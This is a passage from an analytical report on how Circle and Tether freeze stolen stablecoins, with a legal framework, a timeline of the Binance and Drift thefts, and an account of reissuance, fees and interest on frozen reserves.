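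### Should an issuer wait for a court?

In January 2026, prosecutors in New York State wrote to US senators about Circle. According to ICIJ, their main complaints were that Circle refused to freeze USDC at the request of police without a court order, and that it failed to honour orders to return stolen money to victims. Because a payment takes seconds and a court order takes far longer, the prosecutors thought that requiring one often, in effect, let the thief escape.

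They also suggested that Circle has a financial motive to leave tokens frozen and the victim unpaid, because it keeps the interest on the assets behind every USDC, including frozen ones.

The interest on frozen reserves was so small that it is a weak explanation of Circle's behaviour at the time. ICIJ cites a count of at least 119 million frozen USDC. If the reserves behind those tokens earned 4% a year, they would have brought in less than $5 million annually, while Circle's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $865 million. Tether also keeps the interest on its reserves, yet it freezes tokens on request and returns money to victims. The incentive has grown since the Binance theft, when Circle froze $1.1 billion of USDC. At the same rate, the reserves behind those tokens would earn about $44 million a year.

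The Wisconsin case led to a criminal charge against Circle. In about May 2025, a man in Walworth County received a text message from someone calling herself Lenora, who convinced him that they were in a relationship. She steered part of his savings into USDC and then into a fake investment platform. Circle froze the tokens that August under a court order. In December, a judge signed a warrant ordering Circle to invalidate the frozen tokens and send the same number of new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it couldn't, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour for intentionally disobeying the court. Karen Greenway, a former FBI agent, told ICIJ that state prosecutors very rarely bring criminal charges against large financial companies.

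Circle has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Wisconsin court had no jurisdiction, that prosecutors ignored its attempts to find another way to compensate the victim, and that it had no ability to "invalidate and reissue" the tokens. The last point is true of the current contract. But Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces stolen crypto for the firm Cryptoforensic Investigators, told ICIJ that Circle could simply update the code, and that the company often relies on this excuse. Circle didn't answer when ICIJ asked whether it could do this.

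The Wisconsin dispute is thus a poor test of Circle's rule about waiting for a court order, because Circle did freeze when a court told it to. The dispute is over what Circle owed the victim afterwards. Better evidence against the rule comes from the cases Simons describes, in which the order came too late or Circle declined to act without one, and from 15 thefts since 2022 compiled by ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto crime. ZachXBT alleges that Circle was too slow to stop more than $420 million in those thefts. The theft from the trading platform Drift in April 2026 drew most of the attention.

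Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, answered the critics at a press conference in Seoul that month. Gizmodo reports that he said Circle freezes tokens "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts". MEXC's *Circle CEO Says USDC Freezes Require Legal Orders, Not Private Judgment* adds that, on this view, public pressure after a hack isn't a reason to freeze tokens, even if nearly everyone believes they are stolen.

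A few days earlier, Circle had published a longer defence, *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026). *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC* (Okoth, 2026) names its author as Dante Disparte, Circle's chief strategy officer. Disparte argued that Circle freezes only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, and that this restraint, though it frustrates theft victims, protects every other holder from arbitrary or politically motivated freezes. He conceded that the tools for faster action exist but blamed the law for not authorising their use.

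Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued for waiting because if issuers freeze beyond what the law requires, "what a single executive inside a single corporation decides is law". The crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro wouldn't advise Circle any differently, but for a more practical reason.

Shapiro's comment probably explains more than the appeals to principle. If Circle freezes the wrong address, the holder has an obvious target for a lawsuit. If it waits and the thief escapes, the victim has a weaker claim, because Circle didn't take the money and was under no order to freeze it. A careful lawyer would recommend waiting, whatever the company thought of due process.

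For everyone else, letting a theft go through is usually worse than a short wrongful freeze. A wrong freeze that lasts two days is usually a nuisance, though it could ruin a business that has to make payments that week. Stolen tokens that aren't frozen in time are often lost permanently. This favours a quick temporary freeze followed by a judge's review, as long as the freeze ends if nobody obtains an order. Tether freezes quickly, but its contract sets no end date for a freeze and its published policy promises none. Circle's practice has been to wait for the review before freezing, which gives a thief time to move the tokens.

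BlockPort's *Circle will not freeze USDC without court order* reports that the crypto researcher Nic Carter suggested a specialist court that could order freezes "at the speed of the internet", instead of more exceptions to Circle's requirement for a court order. Such a court would need judges on call at all hours and a way to handle addresses whose owners nobody has identified. It would help with USDC much more than with USDT, because Tether already freezes tokens without a court order.

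### What the law requires

The main US statute is the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It regulates companies that issue payment stablecoins, meaning tokens like USDC that people can use for payments and redeem for a fixed amount of money. It takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first.

Under the Act, a licensed issuer must have the technical ability to carry out any "lawful order", and must obey it. The definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. The order has to:

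- come from a court or an authorised federal agency, acting under federal law;
- require the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or block the transfer of its tokens;
- identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision; and
- be open to review or appeal.

A detective's email doesn't meet this definition. On a plain reading, neither does a warrant under Wisconsin law, although state law may bind an issuer separately. But the word "burn" in the definition could matter a great deal to Circle, which told the Wisconsin court that it couldn't burn, or delete, somebody else's USDC. Once the Act applies, Circle will find it hard to tell a federal judge the same thing.

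The Act also treats issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Issuers must be able to block and reject transactions that break federal or state law. In April 2026 the Treasury proposed detailed rules that, according to Gizmodo, would make issuers responsible for monitoring and blocking illicit payments, much as banks are. Such rules would push issuers to do more of their own analysis and make it harder for Circle to argue that it acts only on instructions.

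Tether is based in El Salvador, so the Act applies less directly to USDT. US exchanges and similar businesses may offer a foreign issuer's payment stablecoin only if the issuer can and does comply with lawful orders. If a foreign issuer refuses, the Treasury can declare it noncompliant and bar its token from trading on US platforms. Tether could survive that because so much of its business is elsewhere, but it has strong reason to avoid it.

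Since 1 August 2025, Hong Kong's Stablecoins Ordinance has required a company to hold a licence from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority if it issues a currency-backed stablecoin in the city, or one tied to the Hong Kong dollar anywhere. Licensed issuers must have controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the authority's guidance to them includes blacklisting addresses linked to sanctions or crime. USDT and USDC are tied to the US dollar and their issuers are based elsewhere, so Tether and Circle don't need a licence just because people in Hong Kong own their tokens. Licensed issuers in Hong Kong have to be able to freeze tokens, which matters here mainly as a sign of where regulators are heading.

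Neither law clearly protects an issuer that briefly freezes an address before any order exists. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to obey orders but barely addresses the hours before one arrives. Circle evidently reads it that way. Nine months after the Act became law, Disparte wrote that the legal frameworks for faster action "do not yet fully exist" and asked for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it acts within set limits. Allaire told reporters in Seoul that Circle was discussing with US policymakers a safe harbour for preventive freezes in extreme cases.

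The most likely vehicle is the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets that was still unfinished when Disparte wrote. A January 2026 draft from the Senate Banking Committee contained a version of the idea. It would have let agencies ask an issuer to hold a transaction for up to 30 days without a court order, and it would have protected issuers that complied from lawsuits. This would remove most of Circle's legal reason for waiting, but officials could even block an innocent person's money for a month before a judge saw the evidence. A hold of 48 or 72 hours would handle most urgent cases with much less harm, if courts could decide that fast.

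### Circle's freeze of 29 October 2026

*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether and Circle froze tokens after the theft because Binance and the US government asked them to, and that until recently Circle's philosophy had been to act only on a court order. What was Circle's legal basis for this freeze?

Circle has given only a general reason for its freezes. Daodu reports that Circle's CEO, Jeremy Allaire, announced that the company had frozen over $800 million "in cooperation with law enforcement", a figure that later rose to $1.1 billion. That phrase doesn't identify a court order or a clause of Circle's policy.

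A judge may have acted very quickly. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026), a blog post about the court filings, mentions emergency judicial orders but does not date them. According to Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026), an order already covered the USDC when federal prosecutors asked a court for permanent ownership of it on 23 November. Both are weak sources, though the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) also refers to an earlier "restraint of these same assets".

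It seems more likely that federal agents asked Circle to freeze the funds, Circle did so, and the court orders came later. A Secret Service official said in the Justice Department's announcement that investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds within minutes of the hack, which leaves little time to get a court order. This sequence would fit what Allaire said in Seoul about acting at the direction of law enforcement "or" the courts. It would fit Circle's written policy less well, unless a federal agency gave Circle a binding instruction or Circle decided that a theft this large threatened USDC itself. Circle's terms of use would have allowed the freeze in any case.

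Another court has since told Circle to keep the tokens frozen. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that an Abu Dhabi court issued an injunction in November against Circle and 17 other companies, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. The companies may not lend or swap the tokens or mix them with other assets while the case continues. The injunction doesn't cover Tether, which said it would work directly with Binance. Circle had frozen the tokens weeks before the injunction, so the injunction can't explain that freeze.

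If Circle acted on a request alone, it did what Tether does every week and what the New York prosecutors had asked Circle to do in January. But this request came from the US government during a theft of more than $6 billion, and the world's largest exchange was also asking. Circle may still require a court order from a county detective with one victim and 40,000 missing USDC.

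## Freezing the tokens before they move

A freeze affects only the tokens still at an address when it takes effect. A holder can send tokens on within seconds, but an issuer first has to find out that there is something to freeze. After the theft from Binance on 29 October 2026, Tether and Circle made their first freezes about 40 minutes after the largest single transfer. They and a few others stopped roughly 44% of the money. Seven months earlier, about $230 million of USDC from another theft had crossed Circle's own bridge, and Circle froze none of it.

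### Where the time goes

Before a freeze can work, somebody has to notice the theft, trace the tokens to their current address, and reach the issuer. The issuer then has to decide to freeze them, and its command has to take effect on the blockchain.

A theft can go unnoticed for minutes or months, depending mostly on the victim. People who have paid into a fake investment site may believe for weeks that their money is growing. An exchange watches its balances constantly, but it is also always paying out money from hot wallets. These are addresses whose keys are on machines connected to the internet, so that withdrawals can go out without a person approving each one. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, counts 18.9 million outgoing payments from Binance's largest hot wallet on Ethereum. If a thief gets Binance's own systems to sign a payment, it looks much like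 the others.

Tracing is easiest at the start. Anyone who knows which address the money left can see on the public ledger where it arrived. Tracing takes more work as the thief splits the money among more addresses. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that by 3 November, Elliptic had linked 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions to the Binance theft. Because each address needs its own freeze, tracing and freezing can go on side by side for days, and a tracing mistake can freeze a stranger's money.

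Reaching the issuer depends on contacts. A researcher who deals with thefts every week probably knows whom to message at Tether late in the evening. A county detective working a first crypto case may not, and Tether has more reason to double-check what a stranger tells it. The T3 unit exists partly to shorten this step. TRM also runs an alert system, the Beacon Network, which it used to warn its partners about the Binance money.

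The time an issuer takes to decide depends mostly on whether it waits for a court order, as Circle usually has. This wait can take longer than all the other steps combined.

The blockchain adds little delay. Ethereum adds a new batch of transactions every twelve seconds, so a signed freeze normally takes effect within a minute. Collecting the signatures takes longer, especially for USDT on Tron. Some holders have moved some or all of their tokens before a freeze took effect. In June 2026, Tether froze $72 million of USDT after roughly $48 million had reportedly been moved, according to CryptoSlate's *Did Tether just freeze $72M in USDT*.

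A thief has to exchange stolen USDT for another asset to get the money out of Tether's reach, and nobody can sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in a few minutes at a normal price. A freeze that takes 40 minutes will come too late for many small thefts, but it can still catch much of a very large one.

### The night of the Binance theft

TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and reports that the money left from ten blockchains. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor, according to 凤凰网's *币安遭黑客攻击后约30亿美元被冻结，攻击者仍持有约24亿美元比特币和以太坊* (2026), a Chinese news report. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) notes that North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement, and gives the most detailed account of the freezes. Novaknown is a small site, but it takes most of its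 figures from TRM.

Donnelly found that the attacker prepared for about 37 hours on public blockchains and held a final rehearsal, with a few dollars, about four hours before the attack. In principle, somebody could have recognised these preparations for what they were, but apparently nobody did.

The times below are in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York that day.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
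|---|---|
| 20:05 | Binance's hot wallets start paying the attacker |
| 20:24 | Main sweep: one transaction takes about $2.53 billion from the largest Ethereum hot wallet |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT at the attacker's main address |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance says publicly that it is aware of a "potential security issue" |
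| 21:18 | Allaire announces that Circle has frozen more than $800 million |
| 21:25 | Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, announces a freeze of more than $1.5 billion |
| 22:01 | Ripple, a payments company, freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council moves 8,426 ether out of the attacker's control |

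Monahan wrote to Tether 14 minutes after the main sweep and 33 minutes after the first payments to the attacker. Tracing can't have taken long, because the sweep had just put an enormous sum at a single address. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the time of Monahan's message, relaying a minute-by-minute reconstruction by the Straits Times.

Tether made its first freeze 23 minutes after the message. In that time the company had to check the claim, decide to act on it, and get three of its key holders to sign. That seems fast for a request to block almost a billion dollars.

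Like Monahan, Binance and the US government raised the alarm. Their requests probably explain why Circle acted just three minutes after Tether.

Both issuers acted before Binance had publicly confirmed anything. At 21:29 Binance posted that its users' funds were safe. Around that time, according to Donnelly, Binance's own operations were still sending money into the hot wallet that the attacker controlled. An issuer can protect tokens that are still in a compromised wallet by freezing the victim's address before the attacker moves them. World Liberty Financial did this at 22:26, when it froze the USD1 still at Binance's compromised address.

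Each issuer had to decide separately, and the later ones froze less. Ripple froze RLUSD an hour after Tether's first freeze. By then the attacker had sold 48 million RLUSD, more than Ripple froze. Aave and Coinbase, which issue neither of the large dollar tokens, also intervened. Aave froze the affected markets on its lending platform, and Coinbase blocked transactions involving the compromised wallets.

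Tether and Circle did most of their freezing within roughly the first hour. According to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), Ari Redbord, TRM's head of policy, thought that recovering more would depend on finding money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it. That work is slower and involves many more companies.

### How much the freezes caught

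Donnelly gives the amounts of the largest transfers out of Binance, and Novaknown gives TRM's count of what issuers had frozen by 00:30 UTC. Together, these figures show how much the outcome varied by asset.

| Asset | Taken | Frozen by 00:30 UTC | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | At least 823 million | About 825 million | Nearly all |
| USDT | 2.2 to 2.5 billion | About 1.77 billion | 72% to 80% |
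| RLUSD | About 88 million | 40.5 million | 46% |
| Ether on Arbitrum | At least 8,426 | 8,426 | Unclear |
| Ether on Ethereum's main network | At least 195,000 | None | 0% |
| Bitcoin | 18,270 | None | 0% |
| XRP | 233 million | None | 0% |

The USDT figure is a range because the sources don't quite agree. The main sweep took 1.6 billion USDT on Ethereum, and the attacker received another 612.7 million on Tron, for a total of 2.2 billion. But the 1.77 billion that Tether froze and the roughly 685 million that TRM traced beyond the freezes add up to close to 2.5 billion. Some of the difference may be USDT that Binance's systems sent to the compromised wallet after the sweep. Tether reported freezing less than TRM's figure, nearly $1.57 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026).

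More than half of the stolen value was on Ethereum. The main sweep, a second hot wallet with 28,000 ether, and the USDC there totaled about $3.4 billion. The bitcoin was worth roughly $1.4 billion, the USDT on Tron $613 million, and the XRP $296 million. That leaves around $600 million for the other six networks in TRM's count.

Tether did better on Ethereum than on Tron. About 385 million of the missing USDT seems to have been on Ethereum, where the sweep took 1.6 billion. On Tron, nearly half got away, about 300 million of 613 million. Tether's slow public signing on Tron may have contributed, but the attacker also had a head start because the Tron payments began before the Ethereum sweep.

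#### Why the USDC stayed put

Circle was able to freeze nearly all the USDC because the attacker hadn't moved it after it left Binance. It left in two transfers, of 780 million and 43 million, some time after the main sweep. Together they equal exactly the amount Circle froze at 21:04.

The attacker spent that time converting USDT into other assets. By 21:01 the main address held 971 million of the 1.6 billion USDT from the sweep, so about 630 million had left in 37 minutes, or $17 million a minute. At that pace the rest would have left within another hour. Tether froze much of the 630 million at other addresses, but the attacker exchanged about 325 million USDT for about 122,300 ether.

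The attacker may have started with USDT and left 823 million USDC alone because there wasn't time for both. Or the attacker may have expected Circle to wait for a court order, as it had in earlier thefts, and so treated Tether as the more urgent threat. Investigators also blame North Korean hackers for the Drift theft, in which Circle froze nothing. The second explanation is a guess, but if it is right, Circle's reputation for slowness made its freeze more effective, which can only work once.

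To buy ether quickly, the attacker paid about $2,650 when it was trading at $2,300 to $2,350, a loss of more than 10%. Bitquery's analysis, which Novaknown cites, puts the attacker's total loss on bad prices at about $119 million, most of which went to other traders. So the prospect of a freeze costs a thief money even when the freeze comes too late, though none of that money goes back to the victim.

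#### Why most of the ether and all the bitcoin escaped

Bitcoin, and ether on Ethereum's main network, have no issuer who could freeze them, so noticing the theft earlier wouldn't have helped. Arbitrum's Security Council could act on ether on Arbitrum, but did so almost four hours after the sweep. The ether it recovered, together with 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own token, was worth only about $30 million.

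The same limit applied to Ripple, which could freeze RLUSD but not XRP, a separate crypto asset closely associated with the company. The attacker took the XRP in the first four minutes. On 31 October all of it, $296 million, was still publicly visible at the address where it had arrived, and no one could block it.

The two Ethereum hot wallets had lost about 195,000 ether, but TRM later found the attacker holding more than 420,000, partly because the attacker had exchanged USDT for ether. The ether and bitcoin together were worth about $2.4 billion.

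If every issuer had frozen its tokens the moment they left Binance, they would have caught another 440 to 685 million USDT and the 48 million RLUSD. The frozen part of the stolen funds would have risen from 42%, on TRM's figures, to between 50% and 54%. The attacker would still have kept nearly half of the money, because issuers can freeze no more than the freezable share, the part of a holder's wealth that is in tokens an issuer can freeze.

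In a starker example, TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, almost all of it in ether. The industry froze about $43 million, or 3%. Novaknown attributes the different outcome in 2026 to how much of Binance's money was in tokens with an issuer, rather than to the response. This is right about Bybit, but it leaves out the cases in which the issuer could have frozen the tokens and didn't.

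### Why the totals differ

Estimates of the loss range from $6.34 billion (Binance) to $6.43 billion (Elliptic), with TRM at $6.36 billion and the analysis company Chainalysis at about $6.4 billion. Price changes alone could account for this spread of less than 2%. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM valued the same transfers at $6.36 billion when they happened and at $6.23 billion when it published. Bitcoin, ether and XRP had lost value by then, while the dollar tokens had kept theirs.

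The companies also counted slightly different transfers. Elliptic followed the money across eleven blockchains, and TRM followed it across ten. Binance can compare the ledger with its own books, but it warned its estimate could still change as it reconciled its accounts and prices moved, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026).

The frozen amount varies more, mainly because people counted at different times:

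| Source | When | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | 29 October, 23:35 UTC | $2.54 billion |
| TRM | 30 October, 00:30 UTC | $2.7 billion |
| Binance | 30 October, 19:33 UTC | About $3 billion |
| Binance | 3 November | About $2.85 billion |

Binance's total for frozen assets fell between 30 October and 3 November, which is odd because dollar tokens make up nearly all of it and issuers hadn't announced lifting any freezes. The earlier figure of $3 billion was probably a rough one. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) describes it as a snapshot combining the work of several partners.

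Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that Elliptic got the 44% by dividing the $2.85 billion frozen by the $6.43 billion stolen. Binance's November figures give 45% and TRM's give 42%. The final share could be higher, because Circle's total later reached $1.1 billion, about $277 million more than it froze on the night. If all of that extra money is Binance's and Elliptic counted none of it, the frozen share is nearer to half.

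Estimates of how much the attacker still has also differ. TRM's $2.4 billion covers only ether and bitcoin. EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) reports Elliptic's estimate that the attacker controls $3.28 billion in total, which presumably includes the XRP and other tokens that nobody has frozen.

### The Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, attackers took control of Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, and emptied its main stores of customer money in under 20 minutes. The Defiant, a decentralised finance news site, reports that the money on the platform fell from $550 million to under $250 million and that the damage spread to more than 20 other services. SEAL, Elliptic, TRM and Chainalysis pointed to hackers linked to the North Korean state.

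The attackers converted the stolen funds into USDC and moved about $230 million of it from Solana to Ethereum over Circle's own bridge. There they exchanged it for ether, which Circle can't freeze. Killchain, an opinionated newsletter about crypto crime, gives a higher figure of $285 million and says Circle froze none of it, even though the transfers happened during US business hours while people were documenting the theft in real time.

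If that is accurate, most of the usual delays barely mattered. People had noticed the theft and could follow the tokens on a public ledger, and Circle's staff were at work. Circle could have stopped the transfers by blacklisting the attackers' address on either network, but it had not decided to act.

The episode was embarrassing for Circle because the attackers had chosen to move into USDC, which Circle, an American company, could have frozen at any moment. In the Binance case, by contrast, the attacker gave up more than 10% to get out of USDT. The Drift attackers either had no better way to get their money to Ethereum or didn't expect Circle to act.

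BlockEden.xyz (2026), the blog of a blockchain infrastructure company, argued that the Drift theft had exposed a fatal flaw in Circle's approach. About two weeks after the theft, while critics were still attacking Circle, Tether extended $127.5 million in funding to Drift (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). Tether competes with Circle for the same customers, so the funding was also a way to advertise the contrast between the two companies.

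#### ZachXBT's tally

After Drift, ZachXBT published the list of 15 cases in which Circle responded slowly. If Drift is on it, that one theft makes up over half of the $420 million total, and the other 14 cases average less than $14 million each. Those sums are small next to Binance but more typical of crypto theft. Fifteen slow responses also make it harder to dismiss Drift as an isolated failure.

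The list contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often Circle froze stolen USDC in time. It also doesn't show how Tether would have done in the same 15 cases. ZachXBT's totals are allegations about how much Circle could have stopped. To check them, one would need to know when somebody first gave Circle a specific address in each case, and how much USDC was still there.

A slow response can also be deliberate. Killchain has criticized Tether for not freezing $1.4 billion that moved through a laundering operation under US sanctions. Tether said that freezing tokens on its own initiative during an active investigation could interfere with gathering evidence. Police do sometimes prefer to watch money move, since a freeze alerts the suspects. Killchain didn't believe Tether and suspected that it wanted to keep earning interest on the reserves. Tether's explanation hardly fits Drift, where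 the attackers already knew that everyone was watching.

A Circle spokesperson told CoinDesk that the company freezes assets "when legally required", a defence that Allaire and Disparte explained more fully later that month. This is a coherent reason for not freezing the Drift money, but it is hard to reconcile with what Circle did in October.

### Policy, size or the caller

Within seven months, Circle faced two thefts that investigators blamed on North Korea. In one it froze nothing, and in the other it froze $823 million within 40 minutes of the main sweep, most likely before any court ordered it to. Three explanations seem possible.

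Circle may have changed its policy, and it had good reasons to. Between the two thefts, it faced public criticism over Drift and a criminal charge in Wisconsin, and the GENIUS Act came closer to taking effect. Weeks and Kharif imply that the policy did change. But Circle hasn't announced a new one, and a company that had decided to freeze stolen money on request would have strong reasons to tell victims and police.

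The second explanation is size. The whole Binance theft was about twenty times as large as Drift, and letting it through would have done far more damage to Circle's reputation. But the amounts of USDC differed much less, with 823 million for Circle to freeze in October and about 230 million in April. It's hard to think of a principle that would allow freezing the larger amount but not the smaller one. Under Circle's policy, a freeze would depend on whether the theft threatened USDC itself, and neither theft did so directly.

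Who asked for the freeze probably mattered most. In October, the request came from both the US government and Binance, which owned the USDC that the attacker had taken. Circle faced little risk of a lawsuit because the obvious plaintiff wanted the freeze. The Drift attackers, by contrast, had exchanged other assets for USDC, so nobody could easily claim those tokens as their own. If no federal agency contacted Circle that afternoon, it had only the word of researchers and the public. Circle would then have followed the same policy in both cases, which Allaire described in April as acting at the direction of law enforcement or the courts.

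The size of a theft is hard to separate from who calls the issuer about it. The Secret Service calls within minutes about a $6 billion theft, but usually not about a $14 million one. Even if Circle applies the same rule to both, the victims of the smaller theft have to wait for someone with enough authority to call.

Two cases are too few to settle this. A better test would be a theft of perhaps $50 million in USDC that a researcher like Monahan reports within 15 minutes, with no exchange or federal agency behind the request. Tether might well freeze USDT on that basis, since it already acts on its own analysis. If Circle did the same with USDC, its policy would have changed in practice, regardless of the policy on its website. If Circle waited, the speed of its October freeze would be a poor guide to how it responds to an ordinary theft.

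## What happens to frozen tokens, and to people frozen by mistake

Tether and Circle can freeze stolen tokens within an hour, but deciding who should get them can take years. The issuer may lift the freeze, leave it in place, or transfer the value to a government or a victim. Meanwhile, it keeps the interest on the dollars backing the tokens. Some of the people waiting had no part in the crime or dispute that led to the freeze, and many have never had an account with the issuer.

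### How a freeze can end

The simplest outcome is that the issuer lifts the freeze, but Tether does this for only a few of every hundred addresses it freezes. The holder gets the same number of tokens back, with no compensation for the time they were frozen.

A freeze can also last indefinitely, since neither contract sets an end date. In July 2023, hackers stole $210 million from Multichain, a bridge between blockchains. The Justice Department obtained a seizure warrant and made Circle freeze three of the hackers' addresses, which held about $63 million of USDC. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that the department later told Circle it would lift the warrant because it couldn't identify the hackers. Circle would then have had no basis, according to a court filing, for keeping the addresses on its blacklist, and the hackers would have regained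 control of the money.

Multichain's liquidators in Singapore asked a New York bankruptcy court to prevent this. On 30 October 2025, more than two years after the theft, Judge David S. Jones ordered Circle to keep the tokens frozen until further notice. A group of investors was already suing Circle for the same tokens, and neither they nor the liquidators had received them.

A government can also take the value under a seizure warrant, but the warrant alone doesn't move the tokens. Tether can move the value by deleting the frozen tokens and issuing new ones, either for a government or for a private victim.

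Sometimes a court has to choose between claimants. Traders Union's *Terrorism victims sue Tether over $344M in USDT* reports that victims of Iran-backed terrorism and their families, to whom US courts have awarded billions of dollars, have asked a federal court in Manhattan to make Tether transfer 344,149,759 USDT to them. Tether froze these tokens at two Tron addresses in April 2026. Tether has good reason to wait for a ruling, because if it pays one claimant and a court later prefers another, it may have to pay twice.

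### Deleting tokens and creating them again

Suppose Tether has frozen the address of the scammer who took 40,000 USDT from Ben, and that the address holds 100,000 USDT in all. Ben could get the money back as follows:

1. Tether satisfies itself, probably with help from the police, that 40,000 of the tokens came from Ben.
2. Its key holders sign a call to `destroyBlackFunds`. The scammer's balance falls from 100,000 to zero, and the total supply of USDT falls by 100,000.
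3. Tether creates new tokens, or takes some that are already waiting in its treasury.
4. It sends 40,000 of them to an address that Ben has chosen, perhaps after deducting a fee.

`destroyBlackFunds` deletes an address's whole balance, so Tether can repay Ben this way only by also deleting the other victims' 60,000 tokens. Until Tether reissues those tokens, it owes holders $60,000 less than before and has the same reserves. It may well keep a record and pay the other victims when they come forward, but the contract doesn't require this or link the deletion to any later creation of tokens. Outsiders can see each deletion on the ledger, but they can't easily match it to a repayment, because Tether creates tokens in large batches for ordinary business.

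Tether says it has reissued $1.2 billion of USDT, according to CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026), which summarises the investigation by Weeks and Kharif. Their main example is Bittok Technology, a small exchange in Singapore from which hackers stole $50 million in June 2020. Tether froze some of the stolen money, and another company later acquired Bittok. More than five years after the theft, Tether hadn't returned any of the frozen USDT, a delay that the investigation attributes to wrangling between lawyers.

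Emails show that a lawyer representing Tether told the new owner that Tether would charge a 20% "reissuance fee" on whatever it returned. People involved in other negotiations said that Tether had returned stolen USDT in instalments and charged the same fee. Those accounts are anonymous, but the emails make them more believable. According to CoinLab, the investigation cites no published fee schedule.

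Tether's spokesperson said the fees help cover reissuing and legal costs. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said Tether pays in instalments because other claimants might appear, and complained that "there is no law that guides this". The Multichain and Iranian cases suggest this risk is real, but it's a better argument for paying in stages than for charging a percentage fee. Checking a $10 million claim probably doesn't cost ten times as much as checking a $1 million claim, and Tether also earns interest on the money while it checks.

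### What Circle can do without such a function

Circle's contract has no command for deleting someone else's frozen tokens. Sammis Law Firm's *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle* nevertheless describes a simple process. A federal agency asks Circle to freeze a wallet, subpoenas information about the account, and obtains a seizure warrant from a judge. Circle then sends the contents to the government. This can work when Circle holds the private key for a customer, but it can't work in the same way when a thief holds the key, because Circle can't sign for the thief's address.

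In that case Circle has three options, all of them clumsy:

- If the police have obtained the key, Circle can lift the freeze and let them move the tokens. Anyone else with a copy of the key could try to move them first.
- Circle can create new USDC for the victim and leave the old tokens frozen forever. The old tokens would still count towards the supply, and if a court later released them, Circle would owe the money twice.
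- It can change the contract's code and add a function like Tether's, the option that came up in the Wisconsin case.

If prosecutors win permanent ownership of the USDC from the Binance theft, Circle will have to deliver more than $1 billion from addresses whose keys are presumably in North Korean hands. Changing the code would be the cleanest method, but it would give Circle a new power to take tokens from any holder. A court order could at least limit the first use of that power to named addresses.

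### Who earns the interest

Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, estimated that issuers earn roughly $300,000 a day on $3 billion of frozen tokens. At the 4% yield Santi uses, they would earn closer to $330,000. Santi argues that an issuer has little reason to unfreeze the tokens when it decides on the freeze, sets its length, hears the appeal and collects the interest.

This is partly right, but the issuer was already earning that interest before the freeze. A freeze adds to the issuer's income only if someone would otherwise have redeemed the token for a dollar. A thief usually exchanges USDT for ether instead, so the token stays in circulation and the issuer keeps earning interest. Interest therefore isn't much of a motive for freezing tokens.

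It's a better motive for returning them slowly. Nobody can redeem a frozen token, whereas a victim who gets tokens back may well want dollars. If Tether takes five years to return $10 million, it earns about $2 million at 4%, as much again as a 20% fee. (Interest rates were close to zero for part of Bittok's wait, so it would have earned less in that case.)

An issuer could remove this motive by setting the interest aside and paying it to whoever ends up with the tokens. Several plaintiffs have asked courts for the yield on frozen reserves. Santi mentions two such lawsuits in New York, one by the payment firm Conduit and one by two Thai businessmen. At 4% a year, the businessmen's 42.4 million USDT would have earned Tether about $1.4 million in the ten months before they sued. Tether's terms of service weaken the plaintiffs' claims because they promise holders no interest and make no exception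 for frozen tokens. But the two businessmen say they were never Tether's customers, so the terms may not bind them.

### Sixteen wallets and a bridge

Holders have disputed many freezes. The four in the table differ in who ordered them, whom they hit and how long they lasted.

| Date | Frozen by | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Tether | 42,417,785.62 USDT at ten addresses of two Thai businessmen | More than a year; no ruling by early November 2026 |
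| 23 March 2026 | Circle | 16 addresses, most of them business wallets | Two days for the first release; 11 still frozen on 28 March |
| 30 May 2026 | Circle | 12,606,386 USDC in a contract run by the company Zama | About three days; the court lifted it |
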